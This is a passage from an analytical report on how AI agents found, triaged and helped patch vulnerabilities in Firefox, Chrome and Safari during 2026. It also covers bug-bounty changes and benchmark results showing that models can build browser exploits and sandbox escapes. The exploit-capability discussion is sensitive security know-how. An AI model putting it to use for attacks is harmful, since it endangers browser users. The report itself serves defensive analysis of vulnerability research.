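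The number of reports also differs from the number of vulnerabilities. Most of the 112 reports Anthropic sent Mozilla in its first search described bugs that were not vulnerabilities. Several reports can also describe the same bug. One CVE in a June 2026 Safari update is credited to seven people.

These differences can mislead even experts. Anthropic writes that 22 vulnerabilities were more than anyone had reported in any single month of 2025, yet Mozilla's chart shows 20 to 30 fixes in each of those months. Both can be true if Anthropic counted CVEs and Mozilla counted individual bugs. Comparing the 180 sec-high bugs in Firefox 150 with Anthropic's figure for all of 2025 would be risky for the same reason.

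### Firefox in the autumn

In *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain that Mozilla has since stopped grouping its memory-safety bugs and now gives each one its own advisory, because the rules for assigning CVEs may soon change. They also warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since companies don't have to assign CVEs to vulnerabilities they discover themselves.

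A Firefox update in late September fixed 76 vulnerabilities (Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026)). Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167, of which Mozilla rated 108 high, 52 moderate and 7 low (Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026)). The new way of counting may explain part of the increase. Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September, so each version now covers less time, and versions 158 and 159 came out two weeks apart.

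The autumn lists don't show how many of these bugs agents found. In Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), the first twenty entries are all high-severity. Nine name Mozilla as the reporter, which could mean an agent, a fuzzer or an engineer. Six name Amy Burnett of OpenAI. Apple credits Burnett's Safari bugs to "OpenAI Codex Security", but Mozilla's list gives only Burnett's name and employer.

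In November OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox. Some of Burnett's six may be among them, and Mozilla may have found others independently, so adding the 81 to Mozilla's totals could count some bugs twice.

### Chrome

Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* reports that the next version contained 370 fixes, bringing the total for 2026 to more than 1,800 by late July.

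SecurityWeek attributes the 1,072 fixes to Google's agent harness, but Google itself doesn't. It gives no breakdown by source, and it presents the number as evidence that it fixes bugs faster now that language models write candidate patches for most vulnerabilities. By March 2026, Google had also received more outside reports that year than in all of 2025. Google's own searches, outside reports and the speed of fixing all increased at about the same time. Agents probably found a large share of the 1,072 bugs, since the Chrome team attributes the rising number of security bugs to AI, but Google's figures don't show how large that share is.

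Chrome updates continued to fix large numbers of vulnerabilities into the autumn. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists 327 fixes for Chrome 152 in August, and Google's notes of the same title for Chrome 156 list 353. The table also includes smaller updates covered by Security NEXT, *Chrome corregge 213 vulnerabilità con il nuovo aggiornamento* (2026) and Windows Forum's *Chrome 157 Security Update Fixes 83 Flaws* (2026). Google may have released other updates in the same period.

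| Date in 2026 | Chrome update | Security fixes | Rated critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 August | Version 152 | 327 | at least 8 |
| 20 October | Version 156 | 353 | 6 |
| Late October | Smaller update | 52 | 4 |
| Early November | Version not given | 213 | 7 |
| 11 November | Update to version 157 | 83 | 5 |
| 17 November | Version 158 | 204 | 6 |

Most of these bugs are memory errors. Arghire (2026), in *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes*, counts 163 memory-corruption bugs and 125 use-after-free bugs in Chrome 156, together 82% of the fixes.

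Chrome's release notes credit the person or company that reported each bug, and some credits mention an AI tool. Google rated six bugs in Chrome 158 critical, the same number as in Chrome 156. Of the six in Chrome 158, it credits two to Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, "assisted by Claude", two to Ge without mentioning Claude, and two to Google itself.

| Credit for the critical bugs | Chrome 156 | Chrome 158 |
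|---|---|---|
| Names an AI tool (Claude or Codex Security) | 2 | 2 |
| Xinyang Ge, with no tool named | 3 | 2 |
| Google, with no method given | 1 | 2 |

*Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help* (Arntz, 2026) has a correct headline for the November update if it counts only bugs whose credits mention AI. But Ge reported four critical bugs in four days in October and named Claude for only one, so Claude may well have helped with the others. Google also runs agents over Chrome's code. Agents could therefore have found between four and all twelve of these critical bugs.

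Even less is known about the remaining fixes, because outside researchers seldom mention their tools. The number of fixes in an update also doesn't show when people found the bugs. For instance, an outsider reported one of Chrome 152's critical bugs in March, five months before the update, and earned $25,000 for it.

### Safari and Edge

Apple has credited AI tools by name since at least the spring. *About the security content of Safari 26.5* credits one bug in WebKit, Safari's engine, to two researchers "with Claude, Anthropic". The acknowledgements in *About the security content of Safari 26.6* mention both Claude and Codex Security.

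Two complete lists allow a rough comparison. In Apple's *About the security content of Safari 26.5.2* (2026), from June, 5 of the 31 CVEs name an AI tool: three name Codex Security, one names Claude and one names Z.AI's GLM. In Apple's *About the security content of Safari 26.6.1* (2026), from August, 9 of the 21 CVEs do, and all nine name Codex Security. (9to5Mac's *Safari 26.6.1 patches multiple WebKit security flaws on macOS Sonoma and Sequoia* gives the total as 22.)

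The share rose from 16% to 43%, but one productive team can cause such a jump, and OpenAI had spent about a week searching WebKit. These percentages are minimums, because a credit may omit the tool used. The June list credits one of the remaining bugs to several people, including Khai Tran, without mentioning a tool, but the July acknowledgements list the same name under Codex Security.

A credit doesn't show how much the model contributed, either. Notebookcheck points out that Apple's acknowledgements normally name people and companies, not tools, and that neither Apple nor Anthropic has said how much of the work on the WebKit bugs Claude did.

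The Safari numbers can't be compared with the high-severity counts for Firefox because Apple doesn't rate severity. Most of the Codex Security entries in August describe the effect as an "unexpected Safari crash", which could come from a harmless fault or a serious memory error. The 273 CVEs in Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026) cover operating systems and developer tools as well as Safari, so that total can't be used for the comparison either.

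There is no comparable figure for Edge, because the MDASH results Microsoft published are for Windows. Edge is based on Chromium, so it shares most of its code, and most of its vulnerabilities, with Chrome. Adding a separate Edge total to Chrome's would count many bugs twice.

### What the agents found and missed

The most surprising finds were old bugs, such as a 13-year-old sandbox escape in Chrome and 15- and 20-year-old bugs in Firefox. The Chrome bug was in the code that handles navigation between pages, and SecurityWeek gives its severity score as 9.8 out of 10. One of the Firefox bugs was among several rated sec-high that Mozilla fixed in the browser's XSLT code. Years of fuzzing and human review had missed these serious mistakes, but companies publicise their most striking examples, so we can't tell from them how common such mistakes are.

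Agents also found many possible sandbox escapes. Mozilla published twelve of its reports, and five describe a way out of a sandbox or a step towards one. One is a timing bug in the code that stores websites' databases, and another is a use-after-free in a networking interface. A third is in RLBox, a technology that isolates outside libraries within a process. Mozilla chose the twelve reports to show a range of components, so the proportion means little, but Mozilla says that agents cover this part of the browser much more thoroughly than its fuzzing does. Four of the first twenty entries for Firefox 158 are also sandbox escapes, and Mozilla reported all four.

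Agents have found bugs both in code that fuzzers hardly reach and in code that fuzzers test heavily. Several of Chrome's critical bugs in October and November were in code for 3D graphics, sound and video calls. Zheng and colleagues found little fuzzing of web programming interfaces of this sort. But five of the six bugs that Burnett reported in Firefox 158 were in the JavaScript and WebAssembly code, which fuzzers have tested for years. Park and Yun likewise found new bugs in V8 with AFuzz.

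Some searches failed because the browser was well designed. Mozilla had locked JavaScript's template objects by default instead of fixing each related bug separately, and this blocked its agents' many attempts to escape the sandbox through those objects. Bug counts don't include these blocked attacks, which Mozilla learned about only from the agents' logs. Such logs are valuable because they show which code the agents attacked without success and which code they never examined.

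Agents also missed bugs that other methods found. These may include some of the 41 outside reports and roughly 37 internal finds from other techniques in April, although in some cases another person or tool may just have found the bug first. OpenAI found bugs in Firefox in the autumn, after Mozilla had been running agents for more than half a year. The missed bugs may have been in new code, in files that Mozilla's agents never searched, or in code that they searched without noticing anything. Notebookcheck mentions that Anthropic's AI also missed Bad Epoll, a vulnerability outside browsers that gives an attacker full control of a machine.

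Fuzzing remains productive. The 37 or so bugs Mozilla found by fuzzing and other techniques were more than it fixed from all sources in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla may have cleared a backlog in April or improved its fuzzers, but there is no sign that agents left the older methods with nothing to find. Chrome's security team says fuzzing still works especially well for bugs that require a combination of seemingly unrelated operations. A fuzzer can try millions of combinations that no person or model would have a reason to suggest.

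### What the searches cost

Mozilla and Google described their searches without giving the cost. The closest figure for Firefox comes from Anthropic, which spent about $4,000 on several hundred runs to test whether Opus 4.6 could turn known Firefox bugs into exploits. The model succeeded with two bugs. Most other published costs are for software that isn't a browser.

| Target | What the money paid for | Published cost | Approximate cost per unit |
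|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Several hundred attempts to exploit known bugs | $4,000 | $5–15 per run |
| V8 (Chrome) | AFuzz's searches from past bugs, in several designs | $986–2,846 per test at high effort | $124–528 per real bug |
| OpenBSD (not a browser) | About 1,000 runs with Mythos Preview | under $20,000 | under $20 per run |
| FFmpeg (not a browser) | Several hundred runs with Mythos Preview | $10,000 | $10–30 per run |
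| Linux kernel (not a browser) | One large run of OpenAI's pipeline | $1.2 million | nearly $1,300 per validated vulnerability |

The cost per bug is more informative than the cost per run, because most runs find nothing important. Anthropic says that finding a vulnerability costs about a tenth as much as building an exploit for it. Its two exploits cost about $2,000 each, so a Firefox vulnerability would have cost roughly $200 to find. This very rough estimate is similar to AFuzz's costs in V8.

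The Linux figure is much higher, perhaps because it includes checking whether each bug was exploitable and writing a patch. If the 271 bugs in Firefox 150 had cost between $200 and $1,300 each, the total would have been between about $54,000 and $350,000. A browser maker could afford that, and so could many other organisations.

Outside researchers who spend a few hundred dollars per bug can make a profit, provided nobody else has reported the bug first. The rewards Google had already set for high-severity bugs in Chrome 156 ranged from $1,000 to $10,000, and most were $2,000. The potential profit may help explain why Google received so many reports.

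These cost figures exclude the salaries of the people who built the harness and checked the results. Several companies ran their own models, so the prices they quote may differ from what they spent on computing. The cost per bug will probably rise in code that agents have already searched several times, unless better or cheaper models offset the increase.

### Do more fixes mean that fewer bugs are left?

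Nobody knows how many bugs Chrome had to begin with, and developers keep adding new ones. A large number of fixes could mean that Chrome is nearly free of serious bugs, or that it had tens of thousands of them and only a small fraction have been fixed.

Chrome's figures give no clear sign that the supply of bugs is running out. The number of fixes per version fell from an average of 536 in versions 149 and 150 to 204 in version 158, but by the autumn Google was releasing major versions every two weeks, about twice as often as before. In the four weeks after version 156 it shipped at least 552 fixes, roughly as many as in one of the big summer versions. If the supply were running out, the same effort should find fewer bugs, but the effort probably changed too, since both the models and the number of people using them grew during the year.

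The bugs aren't becoming less serious either, at least in Firefox. Mozilla rated 66% of the 271 bugs in Firefox 150 sec-high, and 65% of the vulnerabilities in Firefox 159 high. If agents had already found most of the serious bugs, a growing share of new finds might be minor. The two groups aren't quite comparable, because the first contains only bugs found with Mythos Preview and the second includes bugs from all sources.

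Better models also keep finding bugs in software that earlier models have searched. Opus 4.6 examined nearly 6,000 of Firefox's C++ files in February, Mythos Preview found 271 more bugs by April, and GPT-6 Cyber found 81 high-severity ones by November. When a model stops finding bugs, it may therefore only have reached the limit of its own ability. Mozilla said in the spring that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, though it was pleased with the direction of the work.

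Apple's credits contain some evidence that points the other way. If people searching independently keep finding the same bugs, the supply of bugs they can find is probably limited. About a dozen of the 31 CVEs in the June Safari update credit more than one finder, which is a lot of overlap for an engine as large as WebKit, although some of these finders may have worked together. Researchers who use the same few models may also find the same bugs even if there are many others. In August, only one of the nine bugs credited to Codex Security had another finder, so OpenAI was then mostly finding bugs that other people had not reported.

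The age of the bugs would help to settle the question. If most of the bugs agents find are many years old, browser makers are working through a stock that should eventually shrink, but if most are recent, developers may be creating bugs as fast as agents remove them. Google's automated system records when each bug entered the code, but Google's account of it includes no overall figures. Among the known examples, the Chrome sandbox escape was 13 years old, while three of the five V8 bugs that OpenAI reported had entered the code only days earlier.

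Even a reliable estimate of the number of remaining bugs would not measure how safe a browser is. Defences such as Chrome's MiraclePtr and Mozilla's locked template objects can stop attacks that exploit undiscovered bugs, and a fix protects only people who have installed the update.

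## Can the findings be triaged, fixed and shipped fast enough?

Finding a bug protects users only once they install a fix. Before that, developers have to confirm the report, work out the cause, and write, test and release the fix. Now that agents find bugs so quickly, any delay after discovery matters more.

### From report to fix in Chrome

Triage means deciding whether a report is genuine, how serious the bug is and who should fix it. On Google's Chrome team, a person used to spend five to 30 minutes on each report, sometimes longer. The team has been handing this work to an automated system that combines fixed rules with language models.

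The system first filters out unsuitable reports, then tries to reproduce the bug. It attaches details that could help with the fix, such as which functions were running when the browser failed. Next it adds a severity rating and works out when the bug entered the code. Finally, it assigns the bug to a part of Chrome and to a person responsible for that part. Google made its severity guidelines clearer so that software could apply them, and developers can change a rating they think is wrong.

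Google estimates that the system saves developers hundreds of hours a month, though it says this is hard to measure precisely. At five to thirty minutes per report, 200 hours would be enough for 400 to 2,400 reports. Google has not published how often the system rejects a real bug or gets the severity wrong. Google uses the severity rating to decide which fixes to release early, so mistakes could lead it to prioritize the wrong ones. In Anthropic's large search of open-source projects, models often overrated the severity of bugs.

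Agents also help fix the bugs. A fixing agent receives the bug's details and proposes several patches. A critic agent picks the best one and prepares material to help a developer judge it. The two agents then revise the patch, as a programmer and a reviewer would, until the code works and follows Chrome's style rules. Other agents write tests and make sure they run on every system and configuration Chrome supports. Google says this can save weeks of a developer's time. A human developer then reviews the result.

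Google doesn't say how many of the agents' fixes developers accept, rewrite or throw away, or how often a fix turns out to be incomplete. Incomplete fixes matter because, as Project Zero observed, attackers like to look for variants of bugs that developers have already patched.

Anthropic has studied how a patching agent can check that its fix removes the vulnerability and keeps the program working as it should. Its researchers built tools that tried to trigger the original bug again after each proposed fix, and separately ran the project's tests to see whether anything else had broken. These checks greatly improved the patches. Anthropic still doesn't guarantee that a patch that passes is ready to use, and it advises maintainers to examine it as closely as any other patch from an outsider. For instance, a patch could block the route to the bug that the test case uses but leave another open.

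### How Mozilla coped

Mozilla has relied more on people. It received Anthropic's 112 reports within two weeks. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says in Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) that the organisation "did mobilize as sort of an incident response". It pulled in several engineering teams to check the reports and write patches, and most of the fixes shipped in Firefox 148 on 24 February.

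Mozilla says its engineers began to land fixes within hours of receiving Anthropic's first reports. The test cases, demonstrations and proposed patches in the reports made this possible. A small test case lets an engineer confirm the bug in minutes and leaves little irrelevant code to search for the cause. A proposed patch shows where the fix might go, even if the engineer writes a different one.

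Mozilla's own pipeline then found far more bugs than Anthropic had sent. Mozilla says more than 100 people contributed code to the effort, while others built the pipeline, sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. It mentions "a lot of work and long days" and says every bug takes care and attention to fix properly.

An organisation can put other work aside for a few weeks, but this surge lasted much longer. Firefox 159 alone fixed 167 vulnerabilities in late October, eight months after Anthropic's first batch. Mozilla has evidently kept fixing bugs at a high rate, but outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping up, because it hasn't published the number of confirmed bugs still waiting for a fix.

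### Stopping bugs before they ship

A bug that developers catch before release needs no urgent update and never reaches users. This is the main advantage of the daily scans of new code, which stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities in Chrome in May. Google also runs automatic checks when a developer submits a change. These suggest safer ways to handle blocks of memory, flag pointers to memory that the program may already have freed, and look for unsafe arithmetic.

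Twenty bugs a month is few compared with the hundreds that Google fixes in each main version, but many of those hundreds are probably old. It would be more useful to compare the twenty with the number of new vulnerabilities that the scans miss, but nobody knows that number. The scans do seem to miss some, because OpenAI reported three V8 bugs within days of their entering the code. If the daily scans were already running, they had probably missed those bugs.

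Google is also trying to make whole classes of bug impossible or harmless, which would leave fewer to fix one by one. By July, 97% of the code that Google writes for Chrome passed strict compiler checks for unsafe use of memory buffers, and the company was extending these checks to outside libraries. A new protection called MiracleObject is meant to neutralise up to 90% of the use-after-free bugs on the main thread of the graphics process, with some loss of speed. Google expects such protections to bring diminishing returns within a few years. In the long term, it plans to rewrite the code with the most past bugs, such as image decoders and font software, in the memory-safe language Rust. The rewrite will take too long to help much with the bugs agents are finding now.

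### The patch gap

Chrome and Firefox are built from public source code, so anyone can see a fix as soon as a developer adds it. An attacker can work out the bug from the fix and attack people who don't have the update yet. The time between a fix appearing in public code and reaching users is called the patch gap. Google keeps its bug reports private until most users have updated, and Mozilla usually keeps its detailed reports private for several months, but neither can hide the fix.

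A change to Chrome's main code typically takes weeks to reach the Stable channel, the version that most people use. For serious bugs, Google shortens the wait by copying the fix into the current Stable version, then watching for new crashes. The remaining delay depends on how often Google releases updates. Google has released a new main version of Chrome every four weeks since 2021 and a security update every week since 2023 (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*).

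The two-week release cycle began on 8 September 2026 with Chrome 153. *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) says the cycle makes the growing number of patches much simpler to manage and keeps the patch gap small. The most serious fixes already went out weekly, so the new cycle probably helps most with less serious ones, which can otherwise wait for the next main version. Microsoft and Brave, whose browsers are based on Chromium, are also adopting the shorter cycle.

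Google kept to this schedule for most of the autumn, with version 155 on 6 October, 156 on 20 October and 158 on 17 November. On 1 December, when another main version was due, Google released an update to version 158 instead. It shipped this update before publishing the list of security fixes, which it promised to add shortly. Shipping first protects users sooner, but companies that test each update before installing it can't tell how urgent it is until the list appears. In July, Google was working on software to write its release notes and CVE descriptions automatically.

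In July, Google was also trying out two security releases a week. It's unclear whether the trial has continued. The Stable updates of 20 and 27 October and 11 and 17 November look more like a weekly schedule, but there may have been others in between.

Google says that triage, fixing, testing and release take one to two days. Its release notes, which give the date each bug was reported, suggest that the whole process often takes much longer. The results below come from the notes for Chrome 155, a later update to Chrome 156, and Chrome 158.

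| Release in 2026 | Critical bugs fixed | Days from report to release, for each bug |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome 155, 6 October | 4 | 6, 8, 25, 83 |
| Update to Chrome 156, 27 October | 4 | 10, 10, 16, 20 |
| Chrome 158, 17 November | 6 | 22, 26, 31, 35, 41, 63 |

The fixes for these 14 critical bugs all took at least six days to reach a Stable release, and eight took more than three weeks. Google's figure may cover only the time that people and agents spend working on a bug, not the time it spends in a queue. Some of the bugs may also have been in new code that Stable users didn't have yet, so there was no need to hurry. Three releases are too few to show whether the process is getting slower.

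The patch gap is shorter than these intervals because it starts only when the fix appears in the public code. If a developer fixes a bug on day 20 and Google ships the fix on day 22, the patch gap is two days. The release notes don't include the date of each fix, so they can't show how much the patch gap has shrunk. The longer interval still matters because someone else with a similar model could find the same bug before it is fixed.

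Mozilla's *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* explains that finished Firefox fixes were also waiting weeks to ship, and that Mozilla increasingly relied on unplanned "dot releases", small updates between main versions. Mozilla therefore scheduled up to three dot releases for each version. This was soon too few, as Firefox 152 had six.

On 1 September Mozilla moved Firefox to a two-week release cycle as well. TechSpot reported that Sylvestre Ledru, a Mozilla director, called the change an "experiment", but Mozilla was still following the new schedule at the end of October.

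Faster releases put more strain on support volunteers and translators. Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026), written for the volunteers who answer users' questions, says that questions rise by about 30% in the first ten days after a release. Those ten days used to make up about a third of each release cycle and now make up more than two thirds. Translators also have to update help pages more often. Mozilla warns its volunteers that shorter quiet periods make burnout a real risk.

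Companies that check every update before installing it have a similar difficulty. Google offers them an Extended Stable channel with fewer major releases, but Mason and Ravichandran call the two-week releases the most secure choice and recommend them for most business users.

A well-timed fix can ruin an attacker's plans. GPT-5.5 found a Firefox bug during OpenAI's safety tests, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. OpenAI says the patch led five of the six registered Firefox entries to withdraw. If so, several teams had probably built their attacks on the same bug. Nobody demonstrated a successful Firefox exploit at the contest.

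### Waiting for the user to restart

Chrome has downloaded updates in the background since 2008, but it installs them only when the user restarts the browser. Many people put this off for days because they don't want to interrupt their work. Google says this wait can contribute significantly to the risk of attack.

Google's most ambitious answer is "dynamic patching". Chrome runs as many separate processes, so it could replace them one after another with updated versions while the user keeps browsing. Google gives the renderer and graphics processes as examples and expects that most updates won't need a full restart. The central browser process would presumably be harder to replace because it coordinates all the others. That would limit the feature's usefulness, since bugs in that process are among the most dangerous. Google was still researching the feature in July, and it's unclear how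 far it has progressed since.

A simpler change has already reached Mac users. Mac applications usually keep running after all their windows are closed. Since version 150, Chrome restarts itself at that point if an update is waiting. Google is also working on saving more of what the user was doing, so that a restart loses nothing. Companies can already set a policy that asks employees to restart Chrome and eventually forces a restart.

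### Too many reports from outside

Browser makers also have to handle bug reports from other people's agents, whether or not the bugs are real. After the surge of reports in early 2026, Google changed Chrome's reward programme to favour bugs that its own agents don't find and reports that its automated system can process.

SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that in the spring Google cut the basic payment for a memory-safety bug to $500, with more for bugs that are easier to reach or exploit. Security researchers pointed out that some rewards were now a tenth of what they had been. Google still offered up to $250,000 for a full chain of exploits against Chrome. It also asked for short reports with little more than a test case, since AI had made long write-ups effortless to produce and Google's own tools could now explain bugs and suggest fixes.

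Mozilla's engineers had welcomed detailed explanations and proposed patches from Anthropic a few months earlier. Google has automated much of the work that these save, so for its Chrome team they are mostly more text to read. A test case is still useful to both teams because it's hard to fake and quick to check.

In October Google raised many of the rewards again, according to *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026). The basic payment for memory corruption rose to $2,000, and researchers can now earn up to $20,000 for a bug that lets an attacker control what Chrome writes to memory in its browser, graphics or network process. Google also introduced a $2,000 reward for medium-severity bugs that don't involve memory safety and brought back a $2,000 bonus for bugs found with new fuzzers. Both seem meant to attract work that differs from what most people's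 agents produce. The new rates also apply to reports from as far back as May that Google has not finished evaluating, so some researchers may have waited five months for a decision.

Mozilla tightened its own bug bounty rules in March. Under Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), researchers must supply a simple test case that reproduces the bug to earn a reward, and reports without credible evidence go to the back of the queue. Mozilla's tools now have seven days to find a bug before outsiders can claim a reward for it, because some researchers had been racing those tools to report the same bugs. The change makes scanning each new change to Firefox less profitable and encourages researchers to look for bugs that Mozilla's tools miss. In a message to its developers, Mozilla linked the new rules to the growing number of AI-assisted reports.

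Mozilla also limited its top reward to attacks that take over the parent process. It planned to sandbox Firefox's graphics process on every operating system during 2026, so it no longer treats a bug in that process as a full sandbox escape.

Other programmes have restricted reports more severely. In August Apple limited the number of open reports after unchecked AI findings flooded its review queue, which raised concerns that credible reports would be delayed too (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). On 1 October a Google programme separate from Chrome's stopped accepting vulnerability reports about the company's open-source products. Google said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some described bugs that didn't exist, and others described real mistakes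 in code that an attacker could never reach. Google plans to give an update on the programme in early 2027.

Keverenge also relays a claim by GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, that Google is "completely overwhelmed" by vulnerabilities that AI models find inside and outside the company. GrapheneOS says this is affecting how Google handles Android's security fixes. This is an outsider's view of Android, not Chrome, but it suggests that even one of the world's richest technology companies may struggle with the volume.

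### The small projects inside a browser

Browsers include a lot of code that their makers don't control, and a small team or a single volunteer may maintain a library that billions of people use. Mozilla could call on more than 100 people when the reports arrived, but most of these library projects can't.

The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program, struggled with bad reports before the large browser searches began. They ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after a surge of AI-generated reports that often lacked detail or a proposed fix, according to SC Media. Ending the payments removes one reason to send careless reports, but anyone can still send them, and serious researchers lose their reward.

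By June curl had become one of the first projects to join Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits. Engineers first ask the maintainers what help they want, then use OpenAI's models to search for bugs. They reproduce every finding themselves, remove duplicates, correct the severity ratings and help write patches. OpenAI says this manual review is extremely valuable because its models still produce many false positives. The maintainers decide which patches to accept.

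Even with this help, fixes arrive more slowly than findings. Early work on 19 projects found hundreds of security issues but led to only dozens of merged patches. Many more were still in coordinated disclosure, in which researchers give developers time to fix a bug before publishing it.

After a library's maintainers fix a bug, browser makers still have to adopt the new version. Google began this year to move all of Chrome's outside libraries to automatic updates, so that Chrome always contains the latest versions. A new version may contain a new bug or even malicious code, so Google also checks each library for warning signs. When a bug affects a library that other products also use, Google keeps the details private until those products are fixed too.

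Google and other donors have given $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, a project that helps open-source maintainers get the tools and support they need to respond to vulnerability reports. That money must cover a very large number of projects and is less than the $17.1 million Google alone paid in bug bounties in 2025. Google also helped found Akrites, which collects vulnerability reports in one place and has a team to respond to security incidents. A shared service could be especially useful for popular libraries, because people searching Chrome, Firefox and other products may all report the same bug to the same volunteer. The service can merge those reports and even supply a patch, but someone who knows the library still has to review the change.

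## How much does the same work help attackers?

An attacker can run the same kind of search as a browser maker on the same public code. But after finding a test case that crashes Firefox, the attacker still has to turn the crash into control of the program, usually escape the sandbox with another bug, bring victims to a malicious page and avoid detection. How much the searches help attackers therefore depends largely on how well models build exploits, an ability that improved very quickly in 2026.

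### From a crash to a working exploit

Anthropic ran the same exploit-building test on Firefox twice. In early 2026, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the bugs the company had reported to Mozilla and asked it to build an exploit. To succeed, the model had to read and write a file on the target machine, as a real attacker would. It succeeded twice in several hundred runs. Anthropic concluded that the model was far better at finding bugs than at exploiting them, which gave defenders the advantage, but doubted that the advantage would last very long.

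That changed in April, when Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview. The model produced a working Firefox exploit in 181 runs, though many of those runs may have exploited the same few bugs.

Both rounds used a JavaScript shell, a program that runs Firefox's JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser or its sandbox. Anthropic said the sandbox would have contained Opus 4.6's two exploits on a real user's computer. The 181 later exploits have the same limitation. However, Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built one browser attack that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandbox. This shows that the model can build a complete attack, but not how often it would succeed.

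*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on two academic benchmarks from spring 2026, which give a broader picture. One of them, ExploitBench, contains 41 old vulnerabilities in V8. For each one, the model receives the vulnerable engine and the patch. Software then checks how far the model gets through 16 steps, from triggering the bug to running arbitrary code in the V8 process. In Chrome, that last step would be like taking over one tab. The protection that confines V8 to its own region of memory stays on.

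ExploitGym is larger, with 898 old vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source programs. The model gets a description of the bug and a test case, and has two hours to build an attack that retrieves a secret. The standard run turns off some protections.

| Test | Protections | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox bugs from Anthropic's first search, several hundred runs | No browser sandbox | 2 successful runs | 181 successful runs |
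| ExploitBench, 41 bugs in V8 | V8's memory sandbox on, no browser sandbox | 0 bugs | 21 bugs |
| ExploitGym, 898 bugs in V8, Linux and other programs | Some off | 15 bugs | 157 bugs |

The 157 successes understate Mythos Preview's ability, because many of the 898 bugs can't lead to a full attack. The benchmark's developers estimate that 60–70% can. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable bugs. In 69 other tasks, it captured the secret by exploiting a different bug from the one it had been given. The benchmark doesn't count these exploits, but they would still be useful to a real attacker.

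Attackers also need exploits that work reliably, since a failed attempt may crash the victim's browser and reveal the attack. For one V8 bug from 2023, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. One of ExploitBench's developers had discussed the approach Mythos Preview used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and both had dismissed it as too complex.

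Newer models do better still. Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 247 ExploitGym tasks in a six-hour version of the test, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The longer time limit probably accounts for some of the increase. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55% (EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026)). The large gap Anthropic saw in Opus 4.6 between finding and exploiting vulnerabilities has therefore become much smaller, at least for this kind of bug.

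Probably few of the 948 would work as the last step in a browser attack, because code inside a browser's sandbox can reach only a small part of the kernel.

### A clear jump in exploiting, a less clear one in finding

Most of these figures for Claude come from Anthropic, which had said its model was too dangerous for general release. Some critics thought the company was exaggerating. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* and treated finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate questions.

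To compare models' ability to exploit vulnerabilities, the reviewers combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and drew a trend line through the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some of the critics had seen scores for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others had compared the two models on benchmarks where both scored near the maximum.

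There was no comparable benchmark for finding bugs in source code, so the reviewers looked at how many vulnerabilities 21 well-known organisations had published. Those rated high or critical exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. The increase coincided with the arrival of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models. Older models might have found many of the same bugs if someone had spent as much on running them.

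There is some evidence that they would have. The security startup AISLE said that even small open models could recognise several of the bugs Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a bug is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Curl provides stronger evidence. Its maintainers had already scanned the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview then found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four false positives. But curl is far smaller than a browser, and it may have had few bugs left to find.

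Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at building exploits. Epoch was uncertain about its practical advantage in finding bugs, which it thought probably lay in fewer false positives and better judgement of severity. The Firefox results fit this conclusion. Mozilla's new pipeline probably explains part of the rise in bugs found between February and April, but Anthropic still saw a huge improvement when it reran the same exploit test.

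The improvement in exploiting bugs matters more to attackers than the improvement in finding them, because an attacker gets nothing from a bug without an exploit. A browser maker can fix a bug without learning how to exploit it, and Mozilla usually does.

### Attacks built from published fixes

Attackers can work from published fixes instead of finding new bugs, because each fix points to a bug that many users still have. Working back from a fix to an exploit used to take experts weeks. A 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant found that attackers needed a month or more to do this for 16 of 25 vulnerabilities.

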